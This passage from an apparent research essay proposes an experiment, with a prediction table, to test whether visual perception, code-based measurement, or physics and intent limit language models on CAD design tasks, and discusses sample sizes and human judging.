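A good first test would give models the same design tasks as pictures, as exact geometry and as both. Möltner and colleagues did something similar for simulation code, and FunCADBench compares results with and without pictures. But adding pictures to exact geometry can't show whether poor visual perception holds models back, because a model that reads pictures badly gains nothing from them. The experiment also needs a condition that supplies accurate visual information. For example, a person could inspect the renders and write down what looks wrong, without suggesting a repair.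 A last condition would add physical tests and a clarified request. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| What the model gets | Sight is the limit | Code can replace sight | Physics and intent are the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | Low | Low | Low |
| Exact geometry | Low | High | Low |
| Exact geometry and pictures | Low | High | Low |
| Exact geometry and a person's notes on the renders | High | High | Low |
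| Exact geometry, physical tests and a clarified request | Low | High | High |

Real results would probably fall between these patterns and vary with the task. Parts with standard features, such as bolts and bearings, should be easier to design from geometry alone than new mechanisms, because designers already know what to measure. Another run could give the model a list of checks, as in the bolt example, to test whether it fails at choosing measurements or at making them.

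The experiment would need many more tasks than FunCADBench has. Reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 40% one takes about 385 tasks per condition if each condition uses different tasks, and fewer if all conditions use the same ones. People would also have to judge the finished CAD models, since the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as human judges did.
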